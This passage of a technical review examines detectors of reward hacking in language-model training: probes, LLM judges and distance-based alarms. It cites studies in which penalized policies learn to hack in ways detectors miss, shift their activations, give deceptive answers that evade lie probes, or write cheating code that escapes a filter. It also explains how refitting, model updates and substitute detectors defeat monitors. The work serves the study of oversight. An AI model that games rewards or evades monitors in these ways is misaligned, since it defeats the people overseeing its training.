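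With a 90% accurate detector, a successful hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 points 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that runs and another 3 if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time when hacking first starts to increase rapidly. It also loses 3 points the 10% of the time that the detector wrongly flags it. The average is 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, so an honest attempt scores higher on average than a hack.

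The same calculation gives a general rule. Let $T$ be the detector's true-positive rate, $F$ its false-positive rate, $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for a correct answer. Honest attempts pay better if

$$w\,(T-F) > 1-s.$$

At $s = 0.35$ and $w = 1$, the penalty makes hacking unprofitable only if $T-F$ exceeds 0.65. The difference is 0.80 for the simulated detector with 90% accuracy, 0.64 for the judge and 0.41 for the probe, so the probe's penalty was too weak even before the model adapted to it. This calculation is only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers within groups and the model's success rate changes during training.

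Other work supports the claim that random errors do limited damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which the reward comes entirely from an unreliable checker. In their model, accuracy improves as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and random errors mainly slow learning. If wrong answers are more likely to pass, training reduces accuracy. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks showed the same reversal.

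*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why a checker that makes random errors can still reward correct answers more than wrong ones on average. If the checker reverses its verdict with probability $p$, an answer with true reward $r$ between 0 and 1 receives an average reward of $p + (1-2p)\,r$. At $p = 0.2$, a correct answer averages 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. In the paper's programming experiments, reversing the verdicts for a whole group of answers 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point on average, with an uncertainty of about three points.

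These errors were redrawn each time, so the checker had no lasting blind spots. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The two checkers differed in both the rate and the kind of errors they made, and each was used in a single run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blind spots.

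Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie-detecting probe to help label pairs of honest and deceptive answers, then trained language models on the labels. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe caught a fraction $T$ of lies at random, a lie would score $2-3T$ on average, so honesty would score higher once $T$ exceeded a third. But policies trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time unless the probe caught at least about 70% of lies, probably because training favoured the kinds of lies that the probe systematically missed.

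GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the results do not depend on the probe's classifications. With a sufficiently sensitive probe, the policies became mostly honest. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty also brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. Direct preference optimization kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on fixed pairs of answers instead of the policy's own attempts, so the policy had fewer chances to learn which lies the probe missed.

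### Which designs helped

Wong and colleagues measured a detector's influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with more influence tended to have less hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but their representations also tended to shift further toward lower probe scores (a correlation of −0.24). Less influence therefore protected the probe but allowed more hacking. The strongest setting, a graded penalty at double weight, caused 40% of runs to collapse into worthless answers that escaped the penalty.

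Dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them eliminated the shift in representations. But hacks that the probe had always missed still spread, and dropping answers brought no benefit with the judge. Even when the researchers dropped every true hack, the model still hacked in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excluded answers that overwrote the tests but either failed or also solved the problem, so training continued to reinforce overwriting in these cases. The dropped category therefore has to include failed attempts and similar behaviour, which requires a low threshold that causes many false alarms.

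Probes trained on hacks from the same environment worked much better. The researchers collected hacks from three unprotected runs and trained a probe that caught 92% of hacks in new answers. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in hacking and the representations did not shift. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but it became less trustworthy in those runs. Its average score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, as large a shift as in the runs with the original probe.

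Another run shows that false alarms can weaken a detector even without any hacks. Its probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly. The penalty suppressed hacking throughout, but it also trained the model to lower its probe scores on acceptable answers. By the end, the probe caught only 48% of a fixed set of known hacks, down from 89%.

Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a detector. When the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, every run without a detector hacked. When it could solve 49%, 60% of those runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed how many runs hacked, so the easier problems prevented some hacking as well as delaying it. A correct answer gets the same reward as a hack, so in a group with many correct answers, a hack's reward is barely above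 average and the hack gets little reinforcement.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same effect in a similar coding environment. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then returned to honest attempts, and finally learned to hack successfully. On easier problems, one of their two models never resumed hacking. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards each update brought the hacking back sooner in both models.

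More capable judges were also harder to exploit, but this did not show up in tests before training. A judge with 85% accuracy before training led to a final programming score of 19.4%, better than the 12.7% from a judge with 86% accuracy.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used lower thresholds and easier problems with both detectors. They also used a stronger judge and replaced the probe's penalty with dropping. The table shows the change in the hacking rate relative to training without a detector.

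| Environment | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe's threshold was very low, and in a separate test it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of acceptable answers. That false-positive rate would be too high for a deployed alarm, but in training it mainly reduces the number of usable examples. The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those in training, which helps explain its small effect.

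Researchers disagree about whether to use a model's internals in training at all. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), Nanda defends research into the practice but does not claim that using it on frontier models would be beneficial overall. He also expects it to be very awkward to fit into current systems for training those models.

### A penalty built without labelled hacks

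Wu and Tang tested a detector that is closer to a distance score because it needs no labelled hacks. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects unrelated to programming, where the two sentences differed only in whether the speaker intended to take an illegitimate shortcut. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction in activation space, and gave smaller rewards to answers that lay further along it.

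The best version multiplied an answer's reward by

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}$$

if its score was above the group average, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above it. On Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, this lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. On Qwen3-4B it fell from 79.0% to 18.1%. Phi-4-mini's success rate on new programming problems, measured with the loophole closed, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. These checks did not use the shortcut direction, so they are independent evidence that hacking decreased.

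With the weaker penalty, $\alpha = 1$, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time, compared with 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$. The formula suggests why. A hack worth 3.5 points and one standard deviation above average keeps 0.9 points at $\alpha = 1$ but drops to −1.6 at $\alpha = 2$, which is worse than the score for an honest failure.

Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training or training with the loophole. They did not report this check for models trained with the penalty, so the direction may always have missed the remaining hacks, or the representations of those hacks may have shifted. Unlike a distance score, the method also requires knowing in advance that the misbehaviour will resemble a shortcut.

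### What carries over to distance scores

The information leak applies fully to distance detectors, because the penalty causes it regardless of the kind of detector. Subtracting a distance from the reward, as the IBL penalty does in InfoRM's latent space, gives a graded signal on every output. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, such signals tended to suppress hacking the most and to put the most pressure on the detector.

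Whether errors are random or systematic matters at least as much for distance. A distance score that misses a fluent, flattering answer will miss most similar answers too. If such answers are no more likely to trigger the alarm than honest ones, $T-F$ is zero or less for that kind of hack, and no penalty weight can satisfy the rule. If distance gives them lower scores than acceptable answers, as Saghir found for hateful tweets, $T-F$ is negative and a larger penalty increases the incentive to hack.

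False alarms would also affect training. A distance penalty would penalize good answers that are unusual, so the policy would learn to write more typical ones. This could happen even without reward hacking, and the drop in distance would make the penalty appear to work.

The success of probes trained on hacks from the same environment does not carry over to distance scores, because a distance score uses no examples of hacks. We also can't infer which hacks a distance score will miss from the ones a probe missed, because the two methods miss different kinds of hacks.

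A distance computed from the policy's own activations may become unreliable during training, because language models can be trained to keep their activations looking ordinary to a monitor. If the distance comes from a separate reward model with fixed weights, the same text always gets the same representation, so the policy can lower its distance only by writing something different. However, fixed weights don't help with hacks that the detector always missed. Cundy and Gleave used a fixed copy of the original model for their lie detector, and many of their policies still became deceptive.

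They recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training. Its errors need to differ from those of the detector used in training, which is hard to arrange. After Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy on the resulting answers fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Probes at different layers were more independent. Training against a probe at layer 22 of 36 strongly affected that probe, somewhat affected the one at layer 18, and barely affected the one at layer 9.

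### Runs that penalized distance

IBL is one case in which researchers penalized distance and then had GPT-4 judge the outputs. An earlier one is a method called AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, developed for standard reward models. They measured the uncertainty of a score as

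$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where $e$ is the answer's last-layer representation, the $e_i$ are those of the answers in the preference data, $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. This resembles Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from zero instead of the reference mean. Because $M$ is a sum and not an average, the uncertainty also shrinks as more data accumulate.

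The reference set here is the reward model's training data, which fits the first premise better than samples from the starting policy do. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports this choice, reporting that the region close to the starting policy does not match the region where the reward model is reliable. A KL penalty failed at smaller divergences than a method that modelled the reliable region directly.

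Zhang, Ton and colleagues first tested the measure with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the measured uncertainty rose along with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. This is evidence that a distance related to InfoRM's can track over-scoring in a standard reward model, although the InfoRM researchers had concluded that their own distance alarm works only in InfoRM's latent space. However, a trend across training doesn't show how well the measure classifies individual answers.

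They then trained policies on human preference data and compared the answers using GPT-4 and human labellers. Policies trained with each answer's uncertainty subtracted from its reward won 33.5% and lost 27.0% of comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning on Anthropic's dialogues, and won 50.0% and lost 30.0% on summaries of Reddit posts. The rounding of these percentages suggests about 200 comparisons for the dialogues and 100 for the summaries. If so, the lead on dialogues could easily be chance.

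AdvPO itself penalizes the distance between the policy's average representation and the average of a set of reference answers. It beat the per-answer penalty by 11.5 percentage points on dialogues and 37 on summaries. Averaging makes the penalty less conservative, because the deviations of two good answers that are unusual in opposite ways cancel out. It can also shrink the penalty for a rare exploit. If 5% of answers lie 20 units away in one direction and the rest average zero, the average moves by only one unit. Part of AdvPO's lead also came from the reference answers, since the version without them did worse on both datasets.

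These comparisons show that penalizing distance can improve answers overall, but they don't show how the penalty affected the distances of the remaining hacks. To find out, researchers would need to have an independent judge label bad answers from policies trained with and without the penalty, then compare the distances of the two groups. If the remaining bad answers had small distances, a stronger penalty would not remove them.

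## Running a distance alarm: thresholds, false alarms, model updates and secrecy

An alarm that detects hacked outputs in an experiment may still be impractical to use. The fourth premise is that operators can act on the alarm without too great a burden, which depends heavily on how rare hacking is.

### Most alarms are false when hacking is rare

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, 0.1% of them exploit the reward model, and the alarm has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The alarm catches 900 of the 1,000 outputs that exploit the reward model but also flags 9,990 acceptable ones, so only 8% of the alarms are correct. At two minutes per alarm, people would need 363 hours to review them all.

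In general, if a share $p$ of outputs are hacked, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F},$$

where $T$ is the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, $F$ would have to fall to 0.09%. It is hard to set a threshold that precisely. With 1,000 ordinary outputs to calibrate on, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-largest distance, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. A 0.09% threshold would depend on a single output.

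A true-positive rate of 90% is also optimistic. Feng and colleagues tested monitors on seven kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, a safety classifier caught 38.8% of the bad conversations on average, and adding a Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. For extreme sycophancy, which is probably the closest of the seven to reward hacking, the rate rose only from 49.9% to 53.8%. With a true-positive rate of 44.8%, about 4% of the alarms in the example would be real.

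### Watching a whole training run

Someone monitoring a training run only has to tell whether hacking has started, not judge every output. The table shows what the alarm from the example would do with a batch of 1,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs hacked | Expected number flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 5% | 55 | 83% |
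| 20% | 188 | 96% |

Without hacking, the number of flagged outputs varies by about three from batch to batch. An alarm set to go off at 20 or more flags would give a false alarm about once in 300 batches, and requiring two such batches in a row would make false alarms very rare. The rule would almost always detect hacking in 5% of outputs, but it would miss hacking in 1% of outputs more than half the time. The operator would need more than 100,000 outputs per check to reliably detect hacking in 0.1% of outputs.

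A more sensitive method is to measure the distance between the batch's average representation and the reference mean, because averaging reduces random variation but preserves a consistent shift. For example, the exploit described earlier, which moved one of 4,096 activations by five standard deviations, was barely detectable in single outputs. If 5% of a batch of 10,000 outputs contained it, the batch average's squared distance from the reference mean would be nearly seven standard deviations above its normal value, provided the reference mean was accurate.

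Comparing outputs over time can also reveal hacking that is hard to see in any single output. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge, adding a bonus to the judge's score for one known quirk, such as self-praise or particular words. Hacking developed in six of eight setups, starting between steps 68 and 478.

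They then gave several detectors the training logs without information about the bonus. Two monitors that judged outputs one at a time each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A language-model agent that compared early outputs with late ones found the hacking in all six, and in five of them it placed the start within 16 steps of when it began. The agent used no distance score and worked after the fact, from the logs of completed runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate for healthy runs.

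### When better outputs set off the alarm

The batch calculations assume that the false-positive rate stays at 1% during training, but successful training also moves outputs away from the reference set. The winner of a best-of-512 selection scores about three standard deviations above average. If the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, that score requires a Mahalanobis distance of at least three. In a representation with 128 coordinates, this shift would raise the share of winners flagged from 1% to about 3%, even if the reward model made only ordinary errors and every winner was a real improvement. In a batch of 1,000, the operator would see about 30 flags instead of 10, as many as if 2% of outputs were hacked.

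Changes in format, length or language can have a much larger effect. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the reference set. The safety classifier alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. If 1% of a million ordinary conversations were in Swahili, they would roughly double the number of false alarms.

An operator who stops training whenever distance rises will therefore lose some real improvements. To tell improvement from hacking, the operator needs a measure of quality independent of the reward model, such as human comparisons of a few hundred outputs from before and after the rise.

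### Refitting or freezing the reference set

When the alarm flags harmless text because it is unfamiliar, the obvious remedy is to add examples of such text to the reference set. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 Swahili conversations, the false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of the bad conversations.

Refitting can make the alarm accept an exploit just as easily. Suppose that a share $q$ of the new reference set contains the same exploit, and that these outputs centre on a point at distance $\delta$ from the centre of the rest along some direction. The new mean is $(1-q)\delta$ from the exploit's centre along that direction, and the variance there is at least $q(1-q)\delta^2$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the exploit's centre is therefore at most

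$$\frac{(1-q)^2\delta^2}{q(1-q)\delta^2} = \frac{1-q}{q},$$

however far away it was originally. If 1% of the reference set is hacked, the limit is 99. With 4,096 activations, the 1% threshold lies about 213 above the average squared distance, so the alarm would catch at most about 11% of later outputs with the exploit, assuming they vary as much as ordinary ones. With 128 coordinates, the alarm could still catch nearly all of them, but if 5% of the reference set were hacked, it would catch at most about 13%.

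Slow drift can escape detection in the same way. If outputs move half a standard deviation between checkpoints and the operator refits each time, the alarm never measures a shift of more than half a standard deviation. After 40 checkpoints in the same direction, the outputs are 20 standard deviations from where they started.

A frozen reference set, like the one in the InfoRM experiments, would show the total drift, but that would include every harmless change. A sensible compromise is to keep one frozen set for measuring total drift and a second set for daily alarms, with outputs added to the second only after people have reviewed them. This would not protect against flattery or other faults that the reviewers also like.

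### A fixed threshold after a model update

When a developer updates the model that the alarm reads, the same reference texts produce different activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of updates on linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates.

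The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. Among the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The other nine are closer to a routine update of a deployed chatbot, because most of the first nine replaced a base model with its chat version and omitted the chat format.

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At that rate, a million outputs would trigger about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In the one test where the rate fell, detection of harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

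AUROC misses these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the order unchanged, but 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. The mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the changes that Shire and Kim measured.

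A distance computed from the updated model's activations would probably be more fragile than a probe, because movement in any direction can raise it. Shire and Kim did not test distance scores, but when they fine-tuned a model with 4,096 activations, the average activations of harmless prompts moved by 16 to 59 standard deviations, almost at right angles to the probe's direction. The smallest shift came from training on general instructions, which left the probe's false-positive rate within a factor of about 1.5 of its target on average. If the activations were independent and their variances did not change, a distance alarm set to flag 1% of harmless prompts would flag about 69% of them after that shift. Real activations are correlated, so the true figure could be quite different.

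Updating the policy does not cause this problem if the distance comes from a separate reward model with fixed weights. The problem returns when the developer retrains the reward model.

Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the prompts' scores. This needed no new labels, but it did not always restore the true-positive rate. For a distance alarm, the operator would also have to recompute the mean and covariance, which takes many more stored texts. Reusing the same texts after each update keeps new exploits out of the mean and covariance.

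The stored texts must also contain no examples of what the alarm is meant to catch. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of their 1,000 prompts with the harmful ones that scored highest, the new threshold let through more than 98% of harmful prompts. The same would happen with a distance score if 1% of the stored outputs were hacks with larger distances than any ordinary output.

### Secret keys and withheld detectors

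Keeping an alarm's details secret may not protect it. Borji's attack on image classifiers also evaded a detector fitted on separate data. Such detectors measure the same natural structure in the activations, which an attacker can learn independently.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* by creating a structure that attackers cannot discover from the original model. They use a secret key to generate a random direction in activation space, then fine-tune the language model so that its activations point along this direction when a response breaks a policy and the opposite way when it doesn't. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. The monitor flags responses whose activations align with the secret direction by more than a set threshold.

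The attacker in their tests knows the original model, the method and how the keys are generated, and can query the deployed model without limit. The attacker does not have the key and cannot query the detector. The attacker's best strategy is to train a substitute detector with a different key, search for harmful prompts that evade it, and hope that they also evade the real one.

At a 1% false-positive rate, 37% of harmful responses found this way evaded the keyed monitor, compared with 79% and 85% for two public safety classifiers. To attack an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers as the keyed monitor, the attacker trained a substitute without seeing the original, and 93% of the resulting responses evaded the original. Withholding a detector therefore gives little protection if an attacker can build a similar one.

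The gain from the key is smaller if the attacker can choose between attacks. When the same search method was used without a substitute detector, 68% of harmful responses evaded the keyed monitor and 75% evaded the probe. An attacker who knew these results would use this simpler attack against the keyed monitor, so a fairer comparison is 68% for the keyed monitor against 93% for the probe.

Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the detector. Reinforcement learning with a penalty from the detector gives the policy this access, so keeping the key secret would not stop the policy from learning to evade detection. Their method also requires labelled violations, which a distance alarm does not. An operator could add a secret key to a distance alarm by measuring distance along randomly chosen directions, but an output whose whole representation matched that of an ordinary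 output would pass with any key.

Withholding a detector from training can work better than hiding it from an attacker. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with a penalty from a simple detector based on word frequencies. By step 240, the model had learned to write cheating programs with few comments, and 339 of 344 escaped the penalty. A second detector, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the programs that escaped. Withholding a detector works only if its weaknesses differ from those of the detector used in training, and the weaknesses of the judges that Wong and colleagues held out did not.

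### What each response tells the optimizer

The response to an alarm determines both its cost and how much the optimizer can learn about the detector.

| Response | What the optimizer learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People review the output and only record the result | Nothing | Staff time |
| A second judge reviews it and only records the result | Nothing | Computing, and hacks that the judge misses |
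| The operator stops the run | At most one verdict per run | Lost training |
| The system discards the output from a best-of-N pool | Nothing, but selection favours undetected hacks | Good outputs that look unusual |
| The developer drops the output from a training update | A little, because undetected hacks still earn rewards | Fewer training examples |
| The developer subtracts a penalty | A verdict or a score for every output | A detector that may stop working |

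A second judge can greatly reduce the number of outputs that people have to review. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones in the first example. That leaves 720 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so people review 1,220 outputs instead of 10,890, and 59% of them are hacked. However, the system misses another 180 hacks. The judge may do worse if it is also unreliable on unusual text.

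The judge also becomes easier to fool if its verdict affects the reward. In the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, the share of hacks that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with a penalty from the judge. The judge was slightly less accurate on these hacks.

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of why stopping a run reveals so little. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to evade, because every model that fails is close to one that passes. If the developer penalizes failure during training, the post expects about 10% of passing models to be aligned, since training would mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If the developer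 instead discards each finished model that fails and tries another idea at random, the odds of alignment among passing models are

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.1} = 1,$$

so half of them are aligned. The developer would need five or six runs on average to get a model that passes.

The second result follows from Bayes' rule, but the first is a guess about how training would behave. The post also acknowledges that rejection helps little if aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and those models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, only about 2% of passing models are aligned.

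Rejection also helps only if the ideas being tried differ in whether they work. All ten of Wong and colleagues' coding runs without a detector ended in hacking, so restarting with another random seed would probably not have helped. A developer who adjusts each new run in response to earlier alarms also starts to optimize against the detector, though much more slowly than training with a penalty would.

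*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to treating training and validation measures as separate kinds of thing. It argues that some measures are better used for training and others for validation. A distance alarm seems better kept for validation, because an operator who trains against it loses a way to notice exploits that nobody has labelled.

### What a credible evaluation must report

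- The true-positive rate for single outputs at a stated false-positive rate, the number of ordinary outputs used to set the threshold, and the share of alarms that would be real at a plausible rate of hacking.
- Separate results for strange-looking exploits and fluent ones, using labels that don't depend on the detector and acceptable answers of similar length to the same prompts.
- The false-positive rate on harmless but unfamiliar text and on good answers from a policy that training has improved.
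- The true-positive and false-positive rates after a model update, before and after recalibration.
- Results against an optimizer that adapts to the alarm, with a full account of what it can see or query, and an independent measure of how much unearned reward it keeps.
- A comparison with simple alternatives, such as a cap on the score, a length limit or a format check.
- The response to each alarm, the hours of review it required, and the quality lost by discarding good outputs or stopping good runs.
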